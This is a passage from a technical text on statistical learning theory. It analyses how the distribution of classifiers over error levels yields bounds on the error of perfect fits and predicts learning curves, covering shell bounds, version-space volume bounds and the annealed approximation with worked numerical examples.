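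Gardner and Derrida had already derived the value 1.448. Physicists also had a lower estimate for the Gibbs learner from the replica method, which was a powerful way to average over training sets but lacked a rigorous justification. According to Haussler and colleagues, this estimate put the transition to perfect generalisation at 1.245, consistent with exhaustive computer enumeration for up to 32 weights.

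More than twenty years later, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formulas for a broad family of models with random inputs, including this one, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Evaluating the formula numerically gives a transition at about 1.249. Above that value, a random perfect fit agrees with the teacher on almost all weights.

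Combined with the ring, this result also covers the worst perfect fit. Between 1.249 and 1.448 examples per weight, almost all of the version space lies very close to the teacher, but the teacher is the only perfect fit that close. Any other perfect fit would reduce the teacher's share of the version space to at most half, so with high probability there is none. The shell bound therefore overestimates the number of examples needed by about 16%. The average number of bad survivors is still exponentially large in this range, because rare training sets leave enormous numbers of them. The union bound uses that average, so it cannot show that a typical training set leaves none.

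A guarantee for every perfect fit is useful only to a learner that can find such a fit. The message-passing algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analyse recovers the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight. They knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds between 1.249 and 1.493, and were inclined to think none exists.

The jump in the bound also depends on whether the problem is realisable. Haussler and colleagues remove every hypothesis that is too close to the teacher from the class and consider learners that make as few training mistakes as possible. When the best remaining hypothesis has an error above about 1.2%, their bound declines smoothly instead of jumping.

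### The same class with a different teacher

The ±1 perceptron is unusual in that, by symmetry, every teacher has the same shells around it. Haussler and colleagues show how much the shells can vary between teachers, using monotone conjunctions on strings of $N$ random bits. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "yes" exactly when every variable in some chosen set equals 1.

Suppose first that the correct answer is always "yes". A conjunction of $k$ variables is right only when all $k$ equal 1, so its error is $1-2^{-k}$ and it survives $n$ examples with probability $2^{-kn}$. There are at most $N^k$ such conjunctions, so the expected number of survivors is at most

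$$N^k\,2^{-kn} = (N\,2^{-n})^k .$$

This becomes small for every $k$ as soon as $n$ is a little above $\log_2 N$. A direct argument gives the same result: each example rules out every variable that equals 0 in it, about half of those remaining. With 1,000 variables, 15 examples leave only the teacher 97% of the time. The finite-class bound, even with the exact factor $(1/2)^n$, requires 1,005 examples at $\delta = 0.05$.

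Now suppose the correct answer is always "no", with the same class and inputs. A conjunction of $k$ variables then has error $2^{-k}$, so long conjunctions, which are very numerous, are almost always right. After 15 examples, an average of about 6,700 two-variable conjunctions still fit, each of them wrong on a quarter of all inputs. By the shell sum, it takes 165 examples to rule out every conjunction with error 1/8 or more with 95% probability, and 426 to rule out every one with error 1/16 or more. If $n = \alpha\log_2 N$, the bound falls only as $(\log\alpha)/\alpha$, with no jump.

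A learner that does not know the teacher cannot tell which of these two curves applies. The shell bound, unlike the finite-class bound, requires the number of hypotheses at every error level, which depends on the teacher and the input distribution. Haussler and colleagues therefore describe their theory as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

It is hard to improve much on this bound using only the entropy curve. For almost any curve $s$, there is a class with this entropy in which, with a probability that does not vanish, some perfect fit has an error as large as the rightmost crossing of $s(\varepsilon)$ with $2\alpha\varepsilon$. Entropy is measured in bits here, so the energy in the upper bound is $-\alpha\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. For errors up to 1/2, the two energies differ by a factor of at most 1.39. The sudden drops can therefore be real features of learning, although a particular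 class, such as the ±1 perceptron, may do better than its entropy alone guarantees.

The argument, like the finite-class bound, applies only to finite classes. For an infinite class, Haussler and colleagues suggest choosing a finite set of classifiers such that every classifier in the class agrees with at least one of them on all but a small fraction of inputs. The best classifier in a finer set is more accurate, but the set has higher entropy. The guarantee then applies only to a learner that chooses from the finite set, not to every perfect fit in the original class.

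### Estimating the counts from training errors

The true errors are unknown, but for a small enough class we can compute the training error of every hypothesis. Langford and McAllester (2004) prove in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* that a histogram of these training errors can replace the unknown counts, though the resulting bound is looser.

Their bound covers hypotheses with any training error, but for a perfect fit it takes a simple form. Let $\hat Q(q)$ be the number of hypotheses whose training error is within a distance $w$ of $q$, where

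$$w = \frac1n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16n^2/\delta)}{2n-1}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of every perfect fit is at most the largest $q$ that satisfies

$$-\ln(1-q) \le \frac1n\Big(\ln\big(2\hat Q(q)\big) + \ln\frac{4n}{\delta}\Big),$$

where we round $q$ up to a multiple of $1/n$ when counting, and replace $2\hat Q(q)$ by 1 if the window is empty. The left side is again the energy per example, and the right side is an estimated entropy plus a small allowance for confidence.

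The replacement works because most hypotheses have a training error close to their true error. Langford and McAllester show that, with high probability, at least half of the hypotheses in each shell have a training error within $w$ of the shell's position. Twice the number of hypotheses in that window is therefore at least the number in the shell. This step averages over the shell, so it holds even though similar hypotheses have similar training errors.

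To see what the histogram can add, take 1,000 examples and a class of $e^{400}$ hypotheses, of which one fits perfectly and the rest have a training error of exactly 1/2. For $\delta = 0.05$, the finite-class bound guarantees an error of at most 40%. The window $w$ is about 0.10, so the bad hypotheses enter the count only when $q$ is at least about 0.4. There the left side is at least 0.51, while the right side is only 0.41. At low $q$ the count includes only the perfect fit, and the bound on its error is 1.2%.

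The drawback is the width of the window, which is 0.28 for 100 examples and still 0.035 for 10,000. The difficulty remains in the limit if the class grows with the data so that $\ln|H|$ stays proportional to $n$. Langford and McAllester argue that the histogram then remains a "smeared out" version of the true distribution, because the high-error shells contain so many hypotheses that some have low training error by chance. They only sketch a proof, for the case where different hypotheses have independent training errors.

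Smearing is especially damaging when many hypotheses fit perfectly. They all have zero training error, whatever their true error, so the histogram cannot separate the good ones from the bad. If $e^{cn}$ hypotheses fit perfectly, the bound is at least the smaller of $w$ and $1-e^{-c}$, apart from rounding, even if they all have very low true error.

Scheffer and Joachims (1999), in *Expected Error Analysis for Model Selection*, had already used the distribution of errors for a different purpose, to predict how well a learner would do with each of several hypothesis classes and so pick a class without training on all of them. Their learner chooses at random among the hypotheses with the lowest training error, so it is the Gibbs learner with a uniform prior whenever a perfect fit exists. They calculate the expected error of the chosen hypothesis from the distribution of true errors, which they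 estimate using the histogram of training errors.

Counting the classifiers at each error level gives a prediction instead of a guarantee, and it depends on stronger assumptions. In his thesis, *Error Estimation and Model Selection*, Scheffer (1999) assumes that the training errors of different hypotheses are independent once their true errors are fixed. This is false for similar hypotheses tested on the same examples. The histogram of training errors also looks too favourable when the sample is small, since some hypotheses have zero training error even when none has zero true error.

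Scheffer tested the method on random Boolean functions of up to six variables. For each of 200 target functions, the method set how many variables the classifier could use, and the learner then fitted the training data within that limit. With 30 examples, the resulting classifiers had an average true error of 7%, compared with 10% when the limit was set by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. With 10 examples, cross-validation was slightly better (27% against 29%), and with 100 examples both errors were below 1%.

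A larger test used 12,902 Reuters news articles and rules based on up to 1,000 words. Averaged over the ten most common categories, the predicted error was about 5%, but the error on articles kept out of training was about 2%. Scheffer attributes this overestimate to the independence assumption. The predictions still ranked the classes fairly well. For eight of the ten categories, the predicted and test errors put the two leading classes in the same order. Assessing a class took about two minutes, while training and testing once took two to three hours. The test had flaws, however. The learner's greedy search might miss the lowest training error, and Scheffer had adjusted the assumed class size after comparing some predictions with test results.

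Both methods need the histogram for a class that may be far too large to list. Some classes have a structure that allows the histogram to be computed without listing every classifier. For example, the leaves of a decision tree with $k$ leaves can be labelled in $2^k$ ways, and the number of training mistakes is the sum of the mistakes at each leaf. A program can therefore build the histogram for all $2^k$ labellings by adding one leaf at a time. Langford used this to compute shell bounds for small decision trees, and Scheffer used the same idea for the news articles.

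Without such a structure, the obvious alternative is to draw random hypotheses and record their training errors. Scheffer points out that this can fail when a class contains one flawless hypothesis among exponentially many useless ones. The sample will almost certainly miss the flawless hypothesis, so the method will predict a useless result even though an exhaustive learner would find that hypothesis. The ±1 perceptron has this problem in a less extreme form. With 1,000 weights, fewer than one hypothesis in $10^{120}$ has an error below 0.25, so a random sample would show only errors near 1/2. But the hypotheses with errors of about 0.25 determine where the bound drops to zero.

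## How does volume bound the share of perfect fits that are bad?

A class that can memorise its training set always contains bad perfect fits, so no valid bound can exclude them all. But they may take up so little of the version space that a random draw from it is almost never bad. Let $V_\varepsilon(S)$ be the prior probability of the bad perfect fits. The *bad share* is $V_\varepsilon(S)/V(S)$, which is also the probability that the Gibbs learner outputs a bad hypothesis when trained on $S$.

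The survival formula limits the numerator, whose average over training sets is

$$\langle V_\varepsilon(S)\rangle_S = \int_\varepsilon^1 (1-E)^n D(E)\,dE \le (1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

Martinetz and Martinetz prove this for classifiers with continuous weights. They point out that this result may not be enough to make the bad share small, because the volume of the whole version space also shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Bounding the share therefore also requires a lower bound on $V(S)$, and the known derivations differ mainly in how they obtain it.

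### Dividing by the flawless hypotheses

A hypothesis with true error zero fits every training set. Let $\tilde p$ be the prior probability of all such flawless hypotheses together. Then $V(S)$ is at least $\tilde p$ for every training set, so the bad share is at most $V_\varepsilon(S)/\tilde p$. The denominator is now a constant, and averaging over training sets gives

$$\left\langle \frac{V_\varepsilon(S)}{V(S)} \right\rangle_S \le \frac{1-\tilde p}{\tilde p}\,(1-\varepsilon)^n \le R\,e^{-\varepsilon n}, \qquad R = \frac{1-\tilde p}{\tilde p}.$$

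Martinetz and colleagues derive this *mean-ratio bound* for a finite class with a uniform prior, where $R = (|H|-|H_0|)/|H_0|$ and $H_0$ is the set of flawless hypotheses. $R$ is thus the number of flawed hypotheses for every flawless one. The mean bad share is at most $\gamma$ if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln R + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

This is the finite-class bound with $R$ in place of $|H|$. If only one hypothesis is flawless, then $R = |H|-1$ and the bound barely improves. If 1,024 of the $2^{20}$ hypotheses are flawless, 100 examples are enough for a mean bad share of 5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whereas the finite-class bound needs 169 to rule out every bad hypothesis with 95% probability. Enlarging the class doesn't weaken the bound as long as the number of flawless hypotheses grows in proportion, but adding only flawed hypotheses increases $R$.

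### Tests in the plane

Martinetz and colleagues tested the bound in their planar experiment, where the points fill a disc evenly except for two opposite gaps of 3.6°. They trained a linear classifier with the perceptron algorithm, which starts from a random direction and corrects the weights after each misclassified point until none remain. They did this 10,000 times for each value of $n$, with new training points each time, and measured each classifier's error on 100,000 test points.

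For at most 25% of the perfect fits to have an error above $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they calculate that the mean-ratio bound requires 60 examples and a VC bound requires 363. In their runs, about 8 examples were enough.

Two of the published figures need correcting. A separating line must pass through both gaps, so it can turn through only 3.6° out of 360°, which makes $R = 99$. The paper puts the flawless directions at 7.2°, which would make $R$ equal to 49, but it gives $R$ as 98. With the corrected value, 60 examples are still required. The paper's VC formula gives 312 examples for a probability of 25%, not the published 363, which corresponds to about 2.5%.

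The two requirements are also not directly comparable, because the VC bound limits the probability that any bad classifier remains, not the average bad share. In the plane we can calculate both quantities exactly. As in the running example, the version space extends to errors $a$ and $b$ on its two sides, but between them there is now a flawless range of width $g = 3.6/176.4 \approx 0.02$ in the same units. Let $s = a+b$. Its density is $n(n-1)s(1-s)^{n-2}$, and for a given $s$ every split between the two sides is equally likely. The parts with error above $\varepsilon$ then have average total length $(s-\varepsilon)^2/s$, out of $s+g$ for the whole version space. The mean bad share is therefore

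$$n(n-1)\int_\varepsilon^1 \frac{(s-\varepsilon)^2}{s+g}\,(1-s)^{n-2}\,ds .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is 28.6% for 7 examples and 24.6% for 8. A truly random perfect fit therefore also needs 8 examples to bring it below 25%, which is consistent with the perceptron runs. The table shows how many examples each calculation requires when the permitted probability is 25% or 5%.

| Quantity limited, and method | 25% | 5% |
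|---|---|---|
| A random perfect fit is bad: exact | 8 | 20 |
| A random perfect fit is bad: mean-ratio bound | 60 | 76 |
| Some bad perfect fit remains: exact | 20 | 35 |
| Some bad perfect fit remains: VC bound | 312 | 348 |

Most of the difference between 60 and 312 comes from the looseness of the VC bound. Tolerating some bad classifiers actually reduces the number of examples needed from 20 to 8. In this small class, the mean-ratio bound requires more examples than are needed to eliminate all the bad classifiers. It is more useful for classes where no number of examples eliminates them all.

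In a second test, Martinetz and colleagues gave the classifier 65 inputs instead of two, using every product of powers of the two coordinates up to degree 10. About 16 examples were enough to reduce the share of runs with error above 0.1 to 25%, while the VC bound requires 8,592. They conclude that a class with many more parameters need not have a much larger $R$. However, they did not calculate $R$ for this class but chose the value that made the bound fit the results, so the test supports the exponential decline with $n$ but is not an independent check of the bound's size. The perceptron algorithm may also favour some perfect fits over others, in which case the fitted value partly reflects the algorithm.

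### Using the volume that remains

The mean-ratio bound gives no guarantee if the flawless hypotheses have prior probability zero. The running example has no gaps, so its flawless hypotheses have prior probability zero and $R$ is infinite. Yet the exact formula with $g = 0$ gives a mean bad share of only 23% after nine examples. On real data there may be no flawless hypotheses. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no neural network has reached zero test error on a real-world dataset, even one as simple as MNIST's handwritten digits.

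The remedy is to leave $V(S)$ in the denominator and measure it. By Markov's inequality, the bad volume exceeds its average by a factor of $1/\delta$ or more on at most a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\frac{V_\varepsilon(S)}{V(S)} \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\delta\,V(S)} .$$

This *observed-volume bound* requires independent examples, a prior fixed in advance and a version space of positive volume. It holds even without a flawless hypothesis or a teacher, and the labels can be noisy, as long as $e(h)$ is the probability that $h$ disagrees with the label of a new example. Because $V(S)$ is never below $\tilde p$, the bound is at least as strong as the guarantee $(1-\varepsilon)^n/(\delta\tilde p)$ that we would get from the flawless hypotheses.

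In the running example with 100 training examples, the average volume is 0.0099. For that volume and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound implies that at most a tenth of the perfect fits have an error above about 0.099. (This uses the simpler $e^{-\varepsilon n}$; the exact power lowers the threshold to 0.094.) The 0.099 is the sum of three logarithms divided by 100: 4.6 for the volume, 3.0 for the confidence parameter and 2.3 for the permitted bad share. The growth-function bound limits the error of every perfect fit, but only to 0.28.

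The actual errors are much smaller than either bound. A volume of 0.0099 means that $a+b$ is 0.0198, so no perfect fit has an error above 2%. Using the density $D(E) = 1$ removes part of the slack, because the average bad volume is then $(1-\varepsilon)^{101}/101$ and the threshold falls to 0.051. The rest of the slack comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for rare training sets that leave a very large bad volume.

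The bound is useful only if the volume shrinks slowly enough as $n$ grows. If the prior gives every labelling of the training inputs the same probability, the volume is $2^{-n}$ and the bound becomes $(2-2\varepsilon)^n/\delta$, which is above 1 for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2. To guarantee a low error, the volume must therefore be much larger than $2^{-n}$. Measuring the volume is also difficult, since guess and check is usually impractical for a large network.

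Markov's inequality applies to one threshold at a time, so we must choose $\varepsilon$ before measuring $V(S)$, rather than solving afterwards for the threshold that gives the desired share. To get around this, we can, for example, list 20 thresholds in advance and use $\delta/20$ for each. With 100 examples, this raises the threshold by $(\ln 20)/100$, or about 0.03.

Blanchard and Fleuret, in *Occam's hammer*, give a more general solution. They consider any procedure that outputs a set of candidates, each with its own predicted property, and bound the share of the set for which the prediction fails. If the volume of the set never falls below a known value, the argument is the one used for the mean-ratio bound, with that value in place of $\tilde p$. If the volume varies without such a limit, they also need a weighting over possible volumes, chosen in advance. For a Gibbs learner, their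 result says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, over both the training set and the random choice, the error $e$ of the output satisfies

$$-\ln(1-e) \le \frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\ln(1/V(S))}{n-1}.$$

With the same numbers, the error in the running example is at most 11.5%. Here the threshold does depend on the observed volume, which requires the extra $\ln n$.

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) traces this use of volume to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997. Their guarantee depended mainly on the volume of a ball in weight space where the training error was zero, and a larger ball gave a better guarantee. The observed-volume bound instead uses the volume of the whole version space, whatever its shape.

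### Counting the guesses

Buzaglo and colleagues reach a similar result by asking how long guess and check can take. They imagine drawing all the guesses $h_1, h_2, \dots$ before drawing the training data. The search ends no later than the first flawless guess, which takes $1/\tilde p$ guesses on average to reach.

The probability that the first $\tau$ guesses contain no flawless hypothesis is $(1-\tilde p)^\tau$. If $\tau$ is about $\ln(2/\delta)/\tilde p$, this probability is at most $\delta/2$. Otherwise, the learner's output belongs to a list of $\tau$ hypotheses that does not depend on the training data. The finite-class bound therefore applies with $\tau$ in place of $|H|$, even if the original class is infinite. Allowing another $\delta/2$ for the failure of that bound and simplifying gives

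$$n > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

as a sufficient number of examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, over the training set and the guesses, the output then has an error below $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that $\tilde p$ is below 1/2 and $\delta$ below 1/5.

This guarantee concerns a single draw. Buzaglo and colleagues convert it into a statement about the bad share by requiring a failure probability of $\delta^2$ and then using Markov's inequality. If

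$$n > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} + 6\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the bad share is below $\delta$. This has a clear advantage over starting from a bound on the average error, because Markov's inequality would then multiply the required number of examples by a factor of order $1/\delta$.

However, the mean-ratio bound gives both guarantees with fewer examples. The bad share averaged over training sets equals the probability that a single draw is bad, so $(\ln(1/\tilde p) + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for the guarantee about a single draw. In the disc with gaps, $\tilde p$ is 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the published guess-and-check bound requires 157 examples for a single draw, and the mean-ratio bound requires 76. For the guarantee about the bad share, they require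 268 and 106 examples respectively.

Counting guesses has an advantage when we want to separate bad luck in the guesses from bad luck in the data. Once the sequence of guesses is fixed, guess and check is a deterministic learner. Buzaglo and colleagues show that for all but a fraction $\delta_h$ of sequences, this learner has an error below $\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta_S$ of training sets, provided that

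$$n > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta_S} + 2\ln\ln\frac{1}{\delta_h}\right).$$

Because of the double logarithm, guarding against unlucky guesses takes few extra examples. In the disc, with $\delta_S = 0.05$, reducing $\delta_h$ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the requirement from 98 to 129 examples. Applying Markov's inequality to the mean-ratio bound would require 215.

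The argument also extends to a teacher that makes some mistakes. Suppose the teacher has true error $\varepsilon^*$, and let $\tilde p$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis equivalent to it. The learner stops at the first guess whose training error is at most $\varepsilon^*+\varepsilon$, and that guess has true error at most $\varepsilon^*+2\varepsilon$ with high probability. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because a training error above zero is weaker evidence than a perfect fit. With $\tilde p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, getting within 0.1 of the teacher's error takes about 3,100 examples instead of 157.

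Both the mean-ratio bound and the guess-and-check bound give a sufficient number of examples before any are collected, but only if $\tilde p$ is known. Since $\tilde p$ depends on the unknown teacher, a real task requires a separate argument that it is not too small, such as a proof that many weight settings of a large network compute the same function as a small network. The observed-volume bound instead uses a quantity that the learner could in principle measure, but only after collecting the data.

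### Learners that favour the bad part

All these results concern a random choice from the version space. If another learner is at most $K$ times as likely as the Gibbs learner to choose from any part of the version space, the probability that its output is bad is at most $K$ times the bad share. In the disc with 200 examples, the mean-ratio bound on the average bad share is about two in ten million, so even with $K = 1{,}000$ the probability would be at most about one in five thousand.

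Martinetz and Martinetz apply this reasoning to gradient descent, the standard way of training networks by small corrections to the weights. They accept that it does not reach every perfect fit with equal probability, but argue that it would need an "exponential" bias towards the bad ones to reach them consistently. This makes a bad outcome seem unlikely but does not rule it out. A deterministic learner puts all its probability on one hypothesis, so with a continuous prior no finite $K$ exists. Random starting weights spread out the results of gradient descent, but those results may still cover only a tiny part of the version space. The outcome depends on whether that part is mostly good or mostly bad, which the volume of the bad fits alone does not determine.

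Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study linear classifiers in two models of random data, with the number of examples proportional to the number of weights and the ratio between them small enough. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the perfect fits have approximately the same true error. The bad share is therefore close to 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below this typical error and close to 0 if $\varepsilon$ is above it. A particular learner may still do much better or much worse than a random choice, because it may select from the exceptional fraction.

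Ordinary training can reach a bad perfect fit if it starts from the wrong weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When they started from random weights and used plain stochastic gradient descent, the network fitted all the training images and classified 84.8% of the test images correctly. When they started from weights already trained to memorise random labels on altered copies of the same images, the network again fitted every training image with its correct label, but its test accuracy was 56.0%.

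The preparation used no correct labels, so the researchers did not need to know which perfect fits were bad. Training moved the weights by about 0.95 times their final size from a random start, but only 0.21 times from the memorising start. These distances suggest that gradient descent found a perfect fit close to the memorising start, where there were bad ones.

This result is compatible with only a tiny share of perfect fits being bad, because the starting point strongly biased training towards one small region. Liu and colleagues largely removed that bias with two common additions to training: random crops and flips of the images, and a penalty on large weights. Test accuracy was then 94.7% from a random start and 94.2% from the memorising start. Whether training from ordinary random weights resembles a random choice from the version space is an empirical question.

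## Can the density of classifiers over error predict a learning curve?

Bounds on the bad share are ceilings, and in the plane they were several times too high. A prediction of the actual error has to use the survival formula at every error level at once. On average over training sets, a fraction $(1-E)^n$ of the prior mass at error $E$ survives $n$ examples. Dividing the surviving density by its total, which is the mean volume $\langle V(S)\rangle_S$, gives the *reweighted density*

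$$Q_n(E) = \frac{D(E)\,(1-E)^n}{\langle V(S)\rangle_S} .$$

Its mean is a prediction of the Gibbs learner's average error:

$$\langle E_n\rangle = \int_0^1 E\,Q_n(E)\,dE .$$

Plotted against $n$, this is a learning curve. Martinetz and colleagues derive it in this form and point out that multiplying $D$ by a constant does not change the curve, because the constant cancels. A class can therefore grow tenfold without changing the predicted curve, provided the proportion of classifiers at each error level stays the same.

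The formula also implies that the predicted error can never rise as $n$ grows, because each new example multiplies the density by $1-E$, which shifts weight towards low errors.

The formula is inexact because it uses the *annealed approximation*, a term from the physics of disordered materials, which here means dividing one average by another. To get the true average, we would divide by $V(S)$ for each training set and then average the results. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, studied the approximation alongside an exact treatment of the randomness in the training set.

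### The density near zero error

With many examples, only low errors matter, and for low errors $(1-E)^n$ is close to $e^{-nE}$. If $D(E)$ is proportional to $E^{\alpha-1}$ near zero, then $Q_n(E)$ approaches a multiple of $E^{\alpha-1}e^{-nE}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha}/n$. Doubling the data therefore halves the predicted error, and when $\alpha$ is large, nearly all perfect fits have about the same error.

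The exponent $\alpha$ acts as a dimension. Suppose a class has $d$ parameters, only one setting has zero error, and the error grows in proportion to the distance from that setting. The mass with error below $E$ then grows as $E^d$, so $\alpha = d$. The planar class has one parameter, the angle, and a flat density, so $\alpha = 1$. For arrows in $N$ dimensions, $\alpha = N-1$. Extra parameters are harmless only if they do not change the shape of $D$. Copying every classifier a thousand times keeps the shape the same, but adding input dimensions raises $\alpha$.

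Densities with other shapes give other rates. If there is a gap in error between the flawless hypotheses and the next best, the error falls exponentially. For example, if half the prior is flawless and half has error $e$, the predicted error is $e(1-e)^n/(1+(1-e)^n)$. If the flawless hypotheses have positive mass but there is no gap above them, the error eventually falls as $1/n^2$. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari and colleagues (1992) use the annealed approximation to derive both the $1/n^2$ rate and the $1/n$ rate for a single correct parameter setting.

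The disc with two empty sectors shows the change from one rate to the other. Its flawless range has width $g \approx 0.02$ in units of error, and the prediction is

$$\langle E_n\rangle = \frac{2}{(n+2)\,(2+g(n+1))} .$$

Up to about 100 examples the second factor is roughly constant and the error falls as $1/n$. Well beyond that it falls as $1/n^2$.

### Boolean networks and exhaustive learning

The idea that volume governs generalisation came from small networks of logic gates. In the late 1980s Carnevali and Patarnello trained such networks on simple tasks, and *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (2013) later replicated their results with a genetic algorithm. According to Parisi's *Complexity and intelligence* (2018), Carnevali and Patarnello proposed that a machine's propensity to generalise a rule depends on the share of its parameter settings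 that implement the rule exactly, which is the flawless mass $\tilde p$. Parisi adds that this share doesn't directly give the number of examples needed.

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, filled this gap by using the whole distribution of errors. They enumerated an ensemble of layered networks with binary weights on a small Boolean problem, and concluded that the learning curve depends only on how generalisation ability ($1-E$ here) is distributed over the ensemble before training.

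In their 1991 textbook, Hertz, Krogh and Palmer derive the same formula and describe a test of it by Schwartz and colleagues. The task was to decide whether a string of 9 to 11 bits contains two or more separate clumps of ones. Schwartz and colleagues obtained the density by enumeration, used it to predict the curve, and compared the prediction with a direct calculation of the average over perfect fits. Both curves approached perfect performance exponentially, but their values differed. Hertz and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulated numerical errors in the density. The annealed step could also have contributed.

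They justify that step by assuming that the volume hardly varies between training sets, which they expect to hold while the examples are few compared with all possible inputs. The plane has infinitely many possible inputs, so the examples are always few by comparison, and we can check the conclusion.

### A test in the plane

With $D(E) = 1$, the reweighted density is $(n+1)(1-E)^n$ and the predicted mean error is

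$$\langle E_n\rangle = \frac{1}{n+2} .$$

To find the exact value, we consider a version space that reaches errors $a$ and $b$ on its two sides. Its average error is $(a^2+b^2)/(2s)$, where $s = a+b$. Every split of $s$ between the sides is equally likely, because the probability that $a > x$ and $b > y$ is $(1-x-y)^n$, which depends only on $x+y$.

When $a$ is uniform between 0 and $s$, the mean of $a^2$ is $s^2/3$, and so is the mean of $b^2$. The average error for a given $s$ is therefore $s/3$. Since $s$ has mean $2/(n+1)$, the exact mean error of a random perfect fit is

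$$\frac{2}{3(n+1)} .$$

The two formulas agree for a single example, where both give 1/3. With four examples, the prediction is 0.167 and the exact value is 0.133. With 100 examples, the prediction is 0.0098 and the exact value is 0.0066. The ratio of the prediction to the exact value approaches 3/2 as the number of examples grows.

The prediction is worse for the bad share. Integrating the reweighted density from $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives $(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$, which for large $n$ is close to $e^{-x}$ with $x = \varepsilon n$. The exact mean bad share tends to

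$$\int_x^\infty \frac{(t-x)^2}{t}\,e^{-t}\,dt .$$

At $x = 5$ the annealed value is 0.0067, nearly four times the exact value of 0.0018. At $x = 10$ it is more than six times the exact value.

A ratio of averages weights each training set by the volume of its version space. In the plane, a larger version space extends further from the teacher and contains worse classifiers, so the ratio gives too much weight to training sets that lead to high error. More data doesn't fix this, because the mean and standard deviation of the volume both shrink as $1/n$, and the standard deviation stays at about 71% of the mean.

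The annealed theory is also inaccurate in high dimension. For random inputs and a large number $N$ of weights, the annealed error approaches $N/n$ once the number $n$ of training examples is well above $N$, while the exact value for a random perfect fit is about $0.62N/n$. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck train a perceptron with 20 inputs to say which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger, and plot its average error over 1,000 training sets alongside the annealed and exact predictions.

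In these cases the approximation predicts the correct rate but not the correct constant. The constant is easier to predict for a related quantity, the information gained from the next example, which is minus the logarithm of the share of the version space that survives that example. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves that the average information gain approaches $d/n$ for any noiseless two-class machine with $d$ adjustable parameters. In the plane it is exactly $1/(n+1)$. The error is the average share removed, which is a third smaller than the average information gain because the share varies so much between examples and training sets.

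$D$ alone therefore does not determine the learning curve. Another class can also have a flat density, but with members that make their mistakes on unrelated sets of inputs. If the class is large enough, then for every training set, very nearly a fraction $(1-E)^n$ of the classifiers with error $E$ fits the data. The version-space volume then hardly varies between training sets, and the mean error is $1/(n+2)$ instead of $2/(3(n+1))$.

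### When the approximation errs on the safe side

The size and direction of the mistake follow from an identity. Write $\phi(S)$ for the bad share, so that $V_\varepsilon = \phi V$. Then

$$\frac{\langle V_\varepsilon\rangle}{\langle V\rangle} = \langle \phi\rangle + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\phi, V)}{\langle V\rangle} .$$

The approximation is accurate if the covariance is small compared with the mean volume. The predicted share is too high, and therefore safe, if the covariance is positive, meaning that larger version spaces have a larger bad share, and too optimistic if it is negative. The same identity holds with the average error in place of $\phi$. In the plane, the average error for a given volume is $2V/3$, so the covariance is positive, and it accounts exactly for the difference between the two formulas.

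The annealed mean error matches the exact one better when the classifiers with zero error have positive volume. In the disc with empty sectors, $V(S)$ approaches the volume of these classifiers, which is the same for every training set. The exact and annealed mean errors then both approach $2/(gn^2)$.

When the covariance is not negative, Martinetz and Martinetz obtain a bound that needs only one number from the density. Let $E_{\min}$ be the lowest error in the class, and let $G$ be the prior mass of hypotheses with error below $E_{\min}+\varepsilon/2$. The mean share of perfect fits with error above $E_{\min}+\varepsilon$ is then at most

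$$\frac{1}{G}\,e^{-\varepsilon n/2} .$$

Unlike the mean-ratio bound, this bound works without any flawless hypotheses, but it declines more slowly. In the plane with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $G$ is 0.05, and the bound on the mean bad share reaches 5% at 120 examples, whereas the full annealed formula reaches it at 28.

Martinetz and Martinetz think a non-negative covariance is more plausible than a negative one. If the average bad volume is a convex function of the total volume, the bad share cannot fall as the total volume grows. They show that this function cannot lie above a straight line throughout. In small networks where they could measure everything by random sampling, the prediction matched or exceeded the mean error of random perfect fits.

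A negative covariance is nevertheless easy to construct. Suppose 1% of the prior belongs to weight settings that compute the same good classifier, with error 0.05. The rest belongs to classifiers that label inputs by coin toss, so many that some always fit the data. With 50 examples, the good classifier fits only 7.7% of training sets perfectly. On the other 92%, every perfect fit has error 1/2. The annealed formula puts the share of coin-toss classifiers among perfect fits at about one in a trillion, because the few training sets that the good classifier fits have by far the largest volumes.

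This example depends on the best classifier making some mistakes and on all the good weight settings making the same ones. A real network has many good settings that make different mistakes, which should weaken the effect. But on real data even the best classifier normally makes some mistakes, and Seung and colleagues found that the annealed approximation generally fails to predict the shape of the learning curve when no hypothesis matches the target exactly. Their analysis covers learners that make training mistakes as well as those that fit the training data perfectly.

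### A two-parameter curve for trained networks

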